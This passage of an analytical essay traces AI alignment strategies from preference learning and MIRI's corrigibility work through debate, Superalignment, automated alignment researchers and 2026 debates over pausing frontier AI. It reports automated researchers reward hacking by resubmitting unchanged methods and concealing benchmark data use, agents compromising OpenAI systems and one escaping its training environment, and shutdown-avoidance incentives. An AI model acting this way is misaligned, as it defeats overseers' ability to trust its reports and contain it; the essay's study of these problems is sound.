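The method can be used on text as well as robots, because a person can compare two paragraphs as easily as two clips. OpenAI researchers began applying it to language models in 2019. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT, released later that year, used a similar method.

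The method therefore survived, and gained a commercial justification because it made language models much more useful. It was developed for simulated robots and games, but its essential assumption was that people can recognise good behaviour when they see it. That assumption is now weakening. Pachocki reports that in this kind of training an AI usually checks the model's actions against a written specification or "constitution." People have largely moved from judging examples to writing the principles. He says this approach can work very well on average but can be brittle, because it relies on training having covered the right situations.

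### MIRI's mathematical programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California, believed that experiments on existing systems would not be enough. In a 2014 research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein argued that people needed a mathematical theory of reliable reasoning and decision-making before building a system smarter than themselves.

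One problem on the agenda was how an agent should treat mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, such as a distant digit of pi. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, so the theory cannot assign the digit a sensible probability. MIRI's 2016 paper *Logical Induction* solved a version of the problem with an algorithm far too slow to use.

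MIRI also worked on corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off, but did not find a satisfactory solution. An agent rewarded only for its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, while one rewarded for being switched off has a reason to switch itself off. Making the two outcomes equally rewarding removes both motives, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the off switch working.

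In 2017 MIRI started a new, mostly unpublished line of research into ways to build AI that would be easier to understand than systems trained by machine learning. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in December 2020 that this research had largely failed, in the sense that he and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. His statement did not cover the 2014 agenda, which a smaller group continued. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The group working on the 2014 agenda left MIRI that year.

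MIRI kept the aim of preventing a catastrophe and replaced the means. Few of the organisations described in earlier sections announced so plainly that their main project had failed. The research may simply have been too hard, whether or not language models had succeeded. Those models are nothing like the transparent agents MIRI hoped to build, but Soares made his statement almost two years before ChatGPT. The mathematics still has supporters elsewhere. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the plan of the AI developer Google DeepMind, describes such work as a worthwhile long-term bet but leaves it out of the company's own approach.

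### Debate and amplification

OpenAI researchers proposed two methods in 2018 for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested training two AI systems to argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The judge does not need to understand the whole subject, because each debater has a reason to point to the exact step where the other is wrong. In their main experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debating programs chose them.

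In amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested later that year, a person divides a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI assistant, and combines their answers. A new assistant then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with this better assistant. The tests used algorithmic puzzles, and a program took the person's place.

Debate assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described how this assumption can fail. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that neither side can find the faulty one, even though both know it exists. Language models later made it possible to test debate in ordinary English. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about stories they could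 not read. People were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. In a wider set of tests by Google DeepMind the same year, debate helped most when the debaters had a text the judge could not see, and the results were mixed otherwise.

Both ideas remain in Google DeepMind's plan, under the name "amplified oversight." Shah and colleagues suggest training two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's answers, and reducing questions that are too hard for people to supervise to ones they probably can. They acknowledge that people may be biased even on fairly simple questions. Language models have made debate easier to study, but the assumption that honest debaters have an advantage has been only partly tested.

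### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees including Dario Amodei, set out a strategy in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that did not depend on one forecast of how hard AI safety would be. In the optimistic case, existing methods such as learning from preferences are nearly enough. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a great deal of scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, the problem is practically unsolvable, and Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm. The company spread its research over several areas, such as studying the internal workings of models and deliberately creating dangerous behaviour in small models to study it.

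This is a hedge in the sense of assumption-based planning, but its signposts are weak. *Core Views* warned that signs of the pessimistic case might be sudden and hard to spot. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. If optimists and pessimists both expect today's models to behave well, Anthropic cannot tell from good behaviour which case it is in.

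A portfolio can also contain items that become outdated. *Core Views* included rewarding a model for following an approved process instead of for its results. OpenAI now tries to avoid rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning, so that the model has less incentive to hide anything in it. The two ideas are hard to combine for models that reason in text. Anthropic could drop such an item without changing its strategy. This flexibility is an advantage of a portfolio, but it also means that almost no single result could show the strategy to be wrong.

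### Superalignment and automated researchers

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 preference paper. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that learning from human feedback would stop working because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The introduction to AXRP's *24* (2023), an interview with Leike, summarised the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability and using it to solve the rest of the problem. Training AI to do alignment research was already one of three pillars of Leike's previous team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

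OpenAI promised the new team 20% of the compute it had secured by then. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received that share. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. Nobody had shown that automated alignment research was impossible, so the team seems to have failed for organisational and political reasons, not because a technical assumption failed.

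Work on the idea continued after the team ended, partly because members took it with them when they left. In December 2023 the team had published an experiment in which a weak model supervised the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the post that introduces the study by Chen and colleagues, mentions an earlier project in which Anthropic's model, Claude, looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both the 2023 experiment and the 2026 study.

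Chen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, trained a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and received its scores on three to five standard tests. The overall score was a geometric mean, so the researchers could not succeed by improving results only on the easy tests. A method that made 80% of the possible improvement on two tests and 5% on a third scored 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%.

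For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test that the automated researchers never saw. The methods selected for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimising for a single benchmark did not produce a fix that generalised.

The study also compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 people experienced in AI safety, covering seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. However, each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the best automated method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. Choosing the highest score overstates performance because some of that score is luck. If 150 equally good methods received scores with random errors, the best would on average appear about 2.6 standard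 deviations better than it was. The human baseline was also weak on three of the seven problems, where no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a person. Five automated researchers working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the computers used for training, which is less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. The automated researchers were assigned to fix reward hacking and other failures, but some engaged in reward hacking themselves. Monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score and concealing the use of benchmark data.

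Chen and colleagues chose problems that benchmarks can score, which they contrast with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. The Superalignment team wanted an automated researcher mainly for those harder tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if the AI is not trying to sabotage it. The results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice, leaving developers confident in a dangerous system. A benchmark gives some protection against this, but only if it is well designed. Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, and counts benchmark design as conceptual. The August study automated the experiments and left most of the conceptual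 work to people.

OpenAI also returned to the idea. In September 2026 it said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. More than half of the intern's successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. The Superalignment team had planned to use an automated researcher to solve the whole problem by July 2027, eight months before OpenAI now aims to have one.

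The purpose of the automated researcher has also broadened. In 2023 OpenAI described it as a tool for alignment, but in 2026 it described a general AI researcher that would work on deep learning and "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that automating alignment research and building AI that improves itself look like very similar technical goals. OpenAI has commercial reasons to want such a researcher whether or not it helps with alignment. Keeping the idea is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety than a separate team with 20% of its compute would have been.

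### Google DeepMind's stated assumptions

Shah and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about automation. They see it as a way to speed up alignment research, not as its primary aim. They plan for a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Unusually, they also list five core assumptions and explain what follows from each, so readers can check these assumptions against later events.

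The first assumption is that developers will continue within the current paradigm, meaning more compute and data, learning and search, and better algorithms. This has held so far, but the definition is broad enough to include reasoning models and agents, so only a very large change would make it false. Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach if a new paradigm replaced this one. If progress merely stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but the dangers it addresses would as well.

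They also assume that AI will keep improving after it reaches human ability. Pachocki says models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and that they can be very useful or dangerous without matching people at everything. He works for a company that sells these models, but he was giving this as a reason for caution. His point also raises a problem for the Superalignment plan, which depends on a system of "roughly human-level" ability. There may never be such a system if models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

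The timing assumption is that nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be before 2030. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is consistent with this, though it is a target rather than a forecast. Because the assumption leaves the date uncertain, it is hard to refute before 2030. It implied that Google DeepMind should concentrate on safeguards it could add quickly to existing systems, which still seems sensible.

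The fourth assumption is that AI research done by AI could accelerate progress. In the model Shah and colleagues use, with a fixed amount of compute and fully automated research, the growth rate of software efficiency A is proportional to

A^(λ − β)

where λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Suppose λ is 1. If λ ÷ β is 0.83, the estimate they cite for computer chess, then doubling efficiency reduces the growth rate by about 13%. If λ ÷ β is 1.2, doubling it raises the growth rate by about 12%. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so it is only weak evidence that growth would slow down.

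The evidence from 2026 makes some acceleration more likely but does not show that it will be self-reinforcing. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of computer time for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures, and its supply of compute also grew. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic said in November, in an amended filing for a stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, so this statement should be read as a warning rather than a measurement.

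Shah and colleagues' last assumption is approximate continuity, which means that general ability does not jump suddenly without a similar jump in compute, data or research effort. They inferred that developers could test their methods as models improve and strengthen isolated environments before they need them. In July 2026, OpenAI did much of this strengthening after agents had already compromised its systems. Progress may have been continuous but still too fast for the people preparing for it. Outsiders cannot check the assumption properly because companies do not publish enough about what goes into each model.

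Testing models as they improve also assumes that the tests will keep working. OpenAI says that environments that seem realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognize as artificial. This assumption is not among the five core assumptions. Similarly, in RAND's exercise with the Army, the examples of arguably load-bearing assumptions came from outside the explicit list.

Shah and colleagues postponed work on some risks until there was more evidence, and part of that evidence has arrived. They did not expect AI to edit its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in the foreseeable future. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in a weekly news roundup that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could usefully edit the weights of language models. This is a good reason to revisit the question, though it is not the same as a model editing itself.

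They also postponed addressing the risk that a model's goals might drift as it learns during use, partly because AI did badly on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test learning from a few examples. Leading models now score highly on the original version, so low scores can no longer justify the delay. The high scores do not prove that the models learn as flexibly as people do, because developers may have trained them on similar puzzles.

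### Old names and new methods

A sceptic could say that these programmes survived only because researchers gave old names to new work. A fair test of this claim is whether a solution to the original problem would also solve the current problem of the same name.

| Name | Original meaning | Use by 2026 | Has the meaning changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Scoring well in a way that defeats the designer's purpose | The same behaviour in language models | Hardly |
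| Learning from human preferences | A reward model learns from people's comparisons | AI usually judges behaviour against written principles | Not in InstructGPT, but substantially since |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | The same, alongside other kinds of AI criticism | Slightly |
| Scalable oversight | People can judge behaviour but cannot afford to do so often | People cannot judge the behaviour without help | Yes |
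| Automated alignment research | An AI researcher that helps to align superintelligence | Agents that reduce known, measurable failures | Yes, in the August study |

The sceptic is right about scalable oversight, because the term came to refer to a different problem. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used it for tasks that people could evaluate, but not often enough to guide a system at every step. Office workers could tell a cleaning robot whose phone was on the floor, for example, but the robot had to learn from only a few such answers. By 2023, OpenAI was using the term for tasks that people find difficult to evaluate at all. A method that learned perfectly from a few answers would solve the first problem but not the second, because it would also learn any errors in those answers.

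The objection fails for learning from preferences, at least up to 2022. InstructGPT used the same kind of comparison and much the same formula as the 2017 paper had used with simulated robots, so someone who knew only that paper could have followed most of the procedure. OpenAI also had a good reason to choose the method again, because customers preferred the results. The later switch from human to AI judges is a larger change, because it removes the person who knows what they want, whose involvement made the method attractive in the first place.

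The term "automated alignment research" suggests more than the work has yet achieved. The title of the August paper claims success on "well-characterized" failures, but Anthropic's post about it omits that word. A reader who saw only the post could easily think that Claude had made progress on the problem OpenAI set in 2023 of how to supervise a system whose failures people cannot recognise.

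## Early release and fast scaling as a safety strategy

OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research needed a period in which AI was useful enough to help but still weak enough to control. The company argued that developers should lengthen that period by releasing models early and building powerful AI soon, because a long wait could end in a sudden jump in capabilities that nobody was ready for. By November 2026, its leaders wanted developers to agree on limits to how capable AI could become. They had kept releasing models, however, so it is not clear how much of the old strategy they had given up.

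### The Charter and GPT-2

OpenAI set out its strategy in its 2018 Charter. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would benefit all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

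In the same document, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. A company at the cutting edge gives its rivals a reason to hurry, so the promise to stop competing was partly a safeguard against a race that OpenAI was joining.

The promise assumed that people could tell when AGI was near. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked who would judge a rival's chances and decide what counted as AGI and which projects were safety-conscious. He wanted OpenAI to publish firmer conditions so that it could not change them later. In the terms of assumption-based planning, OpenAI had chosen a signpost without assigning anyone to monitor it.

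In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model much larger than its predecessor, but at first released only a smaller version. It worried that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model nine months later. OpenAI has since given several explanations for this decision.

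### Short timelines and slow takeoff

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT, makes the fullest case for early release. The company wanted to deploy a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each, so that it would have more than one chance to get AGI right. It also argued that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to adapt and make rules.

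This is a reason to release models instead of developing them in secret, but it does not settle how soon to build the next one. OpenAI went further in a passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong forum discussion. It distinguished the timeline (how long AGI takes to arrive) from the takeoff (how quickly much more powerful systems follow). Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a short timeline and a slow takeoff. They expected short timelines to make it easier for developers to coordinate and to leave less of a "compute overhang," a stock of available computing power that developers could suddenly put to use.

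In its essay, OpenAI expected to become more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms began to outweigh the benefits. It also thought developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, but did not say how anyone would recognise one. An OpenAI leader who calls for a slowdown is therefore not necessarily contradicting the essay.

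Alexander objected that a company that wanted a gradual transition would release one model, wait until society and researchers had absorbed it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He also warned that the hurry might leave researchers less time before superintelligence. Metaculus, a forecasting site, had moved its estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Alexander thought this was probably an overreaction, but if the new estimate was right, researchers had lost 12 of the 20 years they had expected to have.

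Whether to give up early years of research for later ones depends on how much more valuable the later years are. Suppose a year spent studying nearly dangerous AI is worth three years spent studying weaker AI. Giving up 12 early years is then worthwhile only if it adds at least four years at the end. Alexander doubted that hurrying would add much. Companies that had tried to build a lead had lost it within months, and the alignment researchers he had spoken to already had plenty to study.

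### The compute argument

OpenAI stated the argument about unused compute in a single clause, so readers have had to reconstruct the rest. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a later defence of the idea, supplies some of the missing steps. The full argument is roughly as follows.

1. People learn more about controlling AI when they have capable systems to study, so time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it.
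2. A slow takeoff gives them more of this valuable time than a sudden jump does.
3. A large stock of unused compute makes a sudden jump more likely, because developers can scale up a new method at once.
4. The stock of compute that developers could draw on will be larger in the future, as chips improve and investment grows.
5. Building AGI soon does not itself make that stock grow much faster.

The conclusion is that it is safer to build AGI soon, before much more compute is available.

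Suppose the compute available for training doubles every year. Developers who always use as much as they can get will double their training compute each year. If they all stop for five years, their next models could use 32 times as much compute as their last ones, or 1,024 times as much if they stop for ten. This is why the post on short timelines warns that a ban on large training runs would create an overhang.

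However, the calculation is a better argument against stopping than for going faster. One participant in the LessWrong discussion compared working steadily on AGI for ten years with stopping for ten years and then building it almost immediately. AGI arrives after ten years in both cases, but unused compute accumulates only if developers stop. The participant was also puzzled by OpenAI's reasoning because companies in 2023 could still greatly increase their spending on compute, which would have given a system that became dangerous soon plenty of room to grow.

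Alexander's guess at OpenAI's reasoning partly avoids this objection. In his version, intensive research uses up the easy improvements in algorithms, leaving compute as the main limit on progress. Compute grows slowly and visibly, because a company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion for more, and other people notice when it does. A moderately superhuman AI would then be unable to make itself much more capable overnight by finding improvements that people had missed.

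### What happened to compute

Within about a year of the essay, Altman was trying to raise money to manufacture more AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, another LessWrong post, argues that this contradicted the compute argument. If the reason to hurry was to reach AGI before the world had too much compute, it made no sense to speed up the supply. A later addition puts OpenAI's 2025 compute deals at up to $1.5 trillion. That is one critic's estimate of their maximum value, but Altman (2026) acknowledges in *Our principles* that OpenAI's habit of "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird.

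A company can move its computers from one job to another, so compute can be an overhang even if the company uses it as soon as it arrives, contrary to what a defender of OpenAI might argue. Suppose a developer owns 1,000 units of compute, trains its models on 100 and serves customers with the other 900, and someone discovers a training method that is ten times as efficient. If the developer diverts everything to training, its next model can have the equivalent of 100 times as much compute as its last. A developer that owned only 200 units and trained on 100 could manage a factor of 20. Real jumps would probably be smaller, because diverting everything would interrupt service to customers and not every chip suits both jobs. But a larger fleet still makes a larger jump possible, even if all of its computers are already in use.

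Another reply is that rivals would have bought the chips anyway. This is a fair defence of competing for a fixed supply, but not of trying to increase it. The success of ChatGPT probably attracted some of the investment that later paid for data centres. The assumption that developing AI quickly would not add much to the world's compute has therefore held up badly, partly because of OpenAI. Alexander's version has held up slightly better because huge data centres are conspicuous, but they have appeared quickly.

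In 2023 OpenAI suggested that the most advanced developers might agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. Such an agreement could have reconciled the compute argument with a larger supply of chips. By April 2026 OpenAI was still buying compute, but Altman gave a different reason for it: "our fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity." He wanted cheap AI infrastructure so that everyone could use powerful systems. That goal might well justify buying as much compute as possible, but the goal of a slow takeoff probably would not.

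### New explanations for an old release

In early 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a discontinuous moment when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI argued that in a continuous world, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and gave this as its reason for iterative deployment, or releasing systems in steps. This reasoning assumed that progress was continuous, whereas in 2023 OpenAI had treated a slow takeoff as something to aim for because a fast one was also possible.

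If AGI is only one point in a series, the Charter's promise to help a rival in the last stage is hard to apply, because there may be no clear last stage. OpenAI did not draw this conclusion in the Charter's terms, but its new principles of April 2026 omitted the promise, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. In the new principles, Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles changed, but he did not mention the omission. He instead expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

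OpenAI's 2025 text also attributes the cautious release of GPT-2 to the company's old view that AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting this history "in a concerning way," according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025). He argued that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. The reason OpenAI gave in 2019 was the risk of misuse, which supports him because people can misuse a text generator whether or not AGI arrives suddenly.

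OpenAI seems to have revised the passage. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version in which the company "didn't release" GPT-2, while the version on OpenAI's website says it "initially didn't release" the model. In April 2026 Altman called the original concern "a misplaced worry" but credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. Altman thus concedes part of Brundage's point. The worry may not have been misplaced, though, because Altman also says OpenAI was unsure what the effects would be, and a precaution against an unknown risk can be sensible even if nothing goes wrong.

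### Pauses and releases in 2026

The first test of the continuity assumption in 2026 took place inside OpenAI. In July the company reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. It suspended staff's limited access to the model, designed new tests and monitoring, and then restored some access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment."

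That conclusion is partly right, since OpenAI did learn from a limited trial before it gave the model to more people. But its experience with earlier models had not prepared it for the failures. The trial was also internal, whereas in 2023 the company had argued for learning from systems in the outside world. Gradual release cannot prevent any damage a model does before it is released.

Pressure to slow down had meanwhile grown within the industry. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies signed a letter, which Constantin (2026) counts among the forerunners of OpenAI's later proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that progress in AI had to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier," according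 to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

Later that month OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment. It also cancelled its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety problems. Less than two months later, on 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first public model with a "high" ability to speed up AI development, and extended its monitoring in response.

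OpenAI had probably resumed at least some of the paused work by mid-November, because the pause covered testing as well as training, and the company presumably tested GPT-6.2, its new flagship, before selling it. The pause may not have ended, however, since OpenAI might have trained the model before September or exempted it. The news site TechCrunch asked OpenAI whether the pause was still in force, but the summary of its article on InfoCom, a Greek site, does not include an answer.

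OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost," which is plausible. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports scores from Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability. OpenAI's previous flagship scored about 57, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 65. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62. The scores cannot show how far ahead or behind OpenAI would have been without the pause, but they suggest that a company can fall behind in a few months and partly catch up with one release.

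### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for American legislation. Gupta describes them in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

- Developers would have to assess the risks before training or deploying powerful models.
- Government-approved testers and auditors could block unsafe systems.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
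- A new frontier model could not help to build a more capable successor for 60 to 90 days.
- Developers could not train or deploy more capable systems unless they met corresponding safety standards.

Anthropic has taken some of these steps itself. It postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The company also moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports. But it waits only 14 days before letting a new model work on its successors, less than a quarter of the shortest period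 Amodei wants Congress to require. He says voluntary action by individual companies is not enough.

The compute argument gives little reason to object to delays this short. If available compute doubles every year, it grows by about 8% in six weeks and 19% in 90 days. Amodei worries that a sudden jump could instead come from AI helping to build better AI in an accelerating loop. He calls the waiting period a "control rod," after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. OpenAI mentioned in 2023 that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could change things surprisingly quickly, but it then saw short timelines as part of the solution. The aim is still to avoid a sudden jump, but the proposed way to do so is now to wait rather than hurry.

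A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published "People must remain in control of the future." They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers could relax as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. To move past each limit, a developer would have to show its safeguards were adequate. According to Anews, they want the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and suggest tracking progress partly by how well models predict text. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

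Altman and Brockman also argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded what they could understand. OpenAI says monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom. This weakens the premise behind early release that each system teaches people how to handle the next. People may learn less from each release if they understand less of what the new model is doing.

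OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had already called for special rules for superintelligence in 2023, and wanted the public to help decide the limits, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes. They warned against applying similar standards to much weaker technology. The new proposal also addresses the Charter's concern about a race. OpenAI's answer in 2018 was to stop competing under certain conditions, but in 2026 it wanted everyone to follow the same rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind.

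Amodei says his company's "theory of change remains the same today," although everything is happening faster. He still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down is not enough and has proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

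Others oppose slowing down at all. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that companies should decide for themselves whether to release a model and that no new laws were needed, according to 444's *Az OpenAI vezetője szerint igazuk van azoknak, akik félnek a mesterséges intelligenciától* (2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has argued for lighter rules because China could catch up. To address this, Amodei would combine the rules with a block on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The block might preserve America's lead, but only if the government can enforce it.

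Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, reports a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects established companies to write the rules in their own favour. This is a serious risk, since a small firm cannot easily pay for audits and resident evaluators. Rules that apply only to frontier models would spare most small firms, but they could still discourage a new company from trying to reach the frontier.

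### Safety and commercial motives

The table classifies the main parts of OpenAI's strategy by what its leaders had said by the end of November 2026.

| Part of the strategy | Earlier position | Position in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual release | Developers learn from each model and society adapts | The same, and wide access spreads power and helps society defend itself | Means kept and justification extended |
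| Expansion of compute | Leave little compute unused | Buy huge amounts to make AI cheap for everyone | Means kept and justification replaced |
| Short timelines | Build AGI soon to get a slow takeoff | Slow down and agree on limits | Aim kept and means replaced, so far mostly in words |
| Preventing a race | Stop competing and help a safer rival | Apply common limits to every developer | Aim kept and means replaced |

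OpenAI never dropped gradual release, and Altman describes the company's new principle of "resilience" as an expansion of it. One example he gives is using capable models to secure important software. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето* reports that Brockman made a similar argument for building stronger models, saying that defenders need the most capable AI because hackers are getting it too. This argument is reasonable if defenders get a model well before attackers do. A public release shortens that head start, so the argument supports giving models to defenders first more than releasing them widely.

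Sceptics think a simpler explanation for the changing reasons is that releasing AI models makes money. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suspected that the case for short timelines rationalised what Altman wanted to do anyway. When Jan Leike left the Superalignment team in 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business.

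Commercial and technical motives are also hard to separate because the technical ones led to the commercial ones. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that it had not expected scaling to matter so much at first. When it realised this assumption was wrong, it concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough money, and it adopted a new structure that brought in investors who wanted a return.

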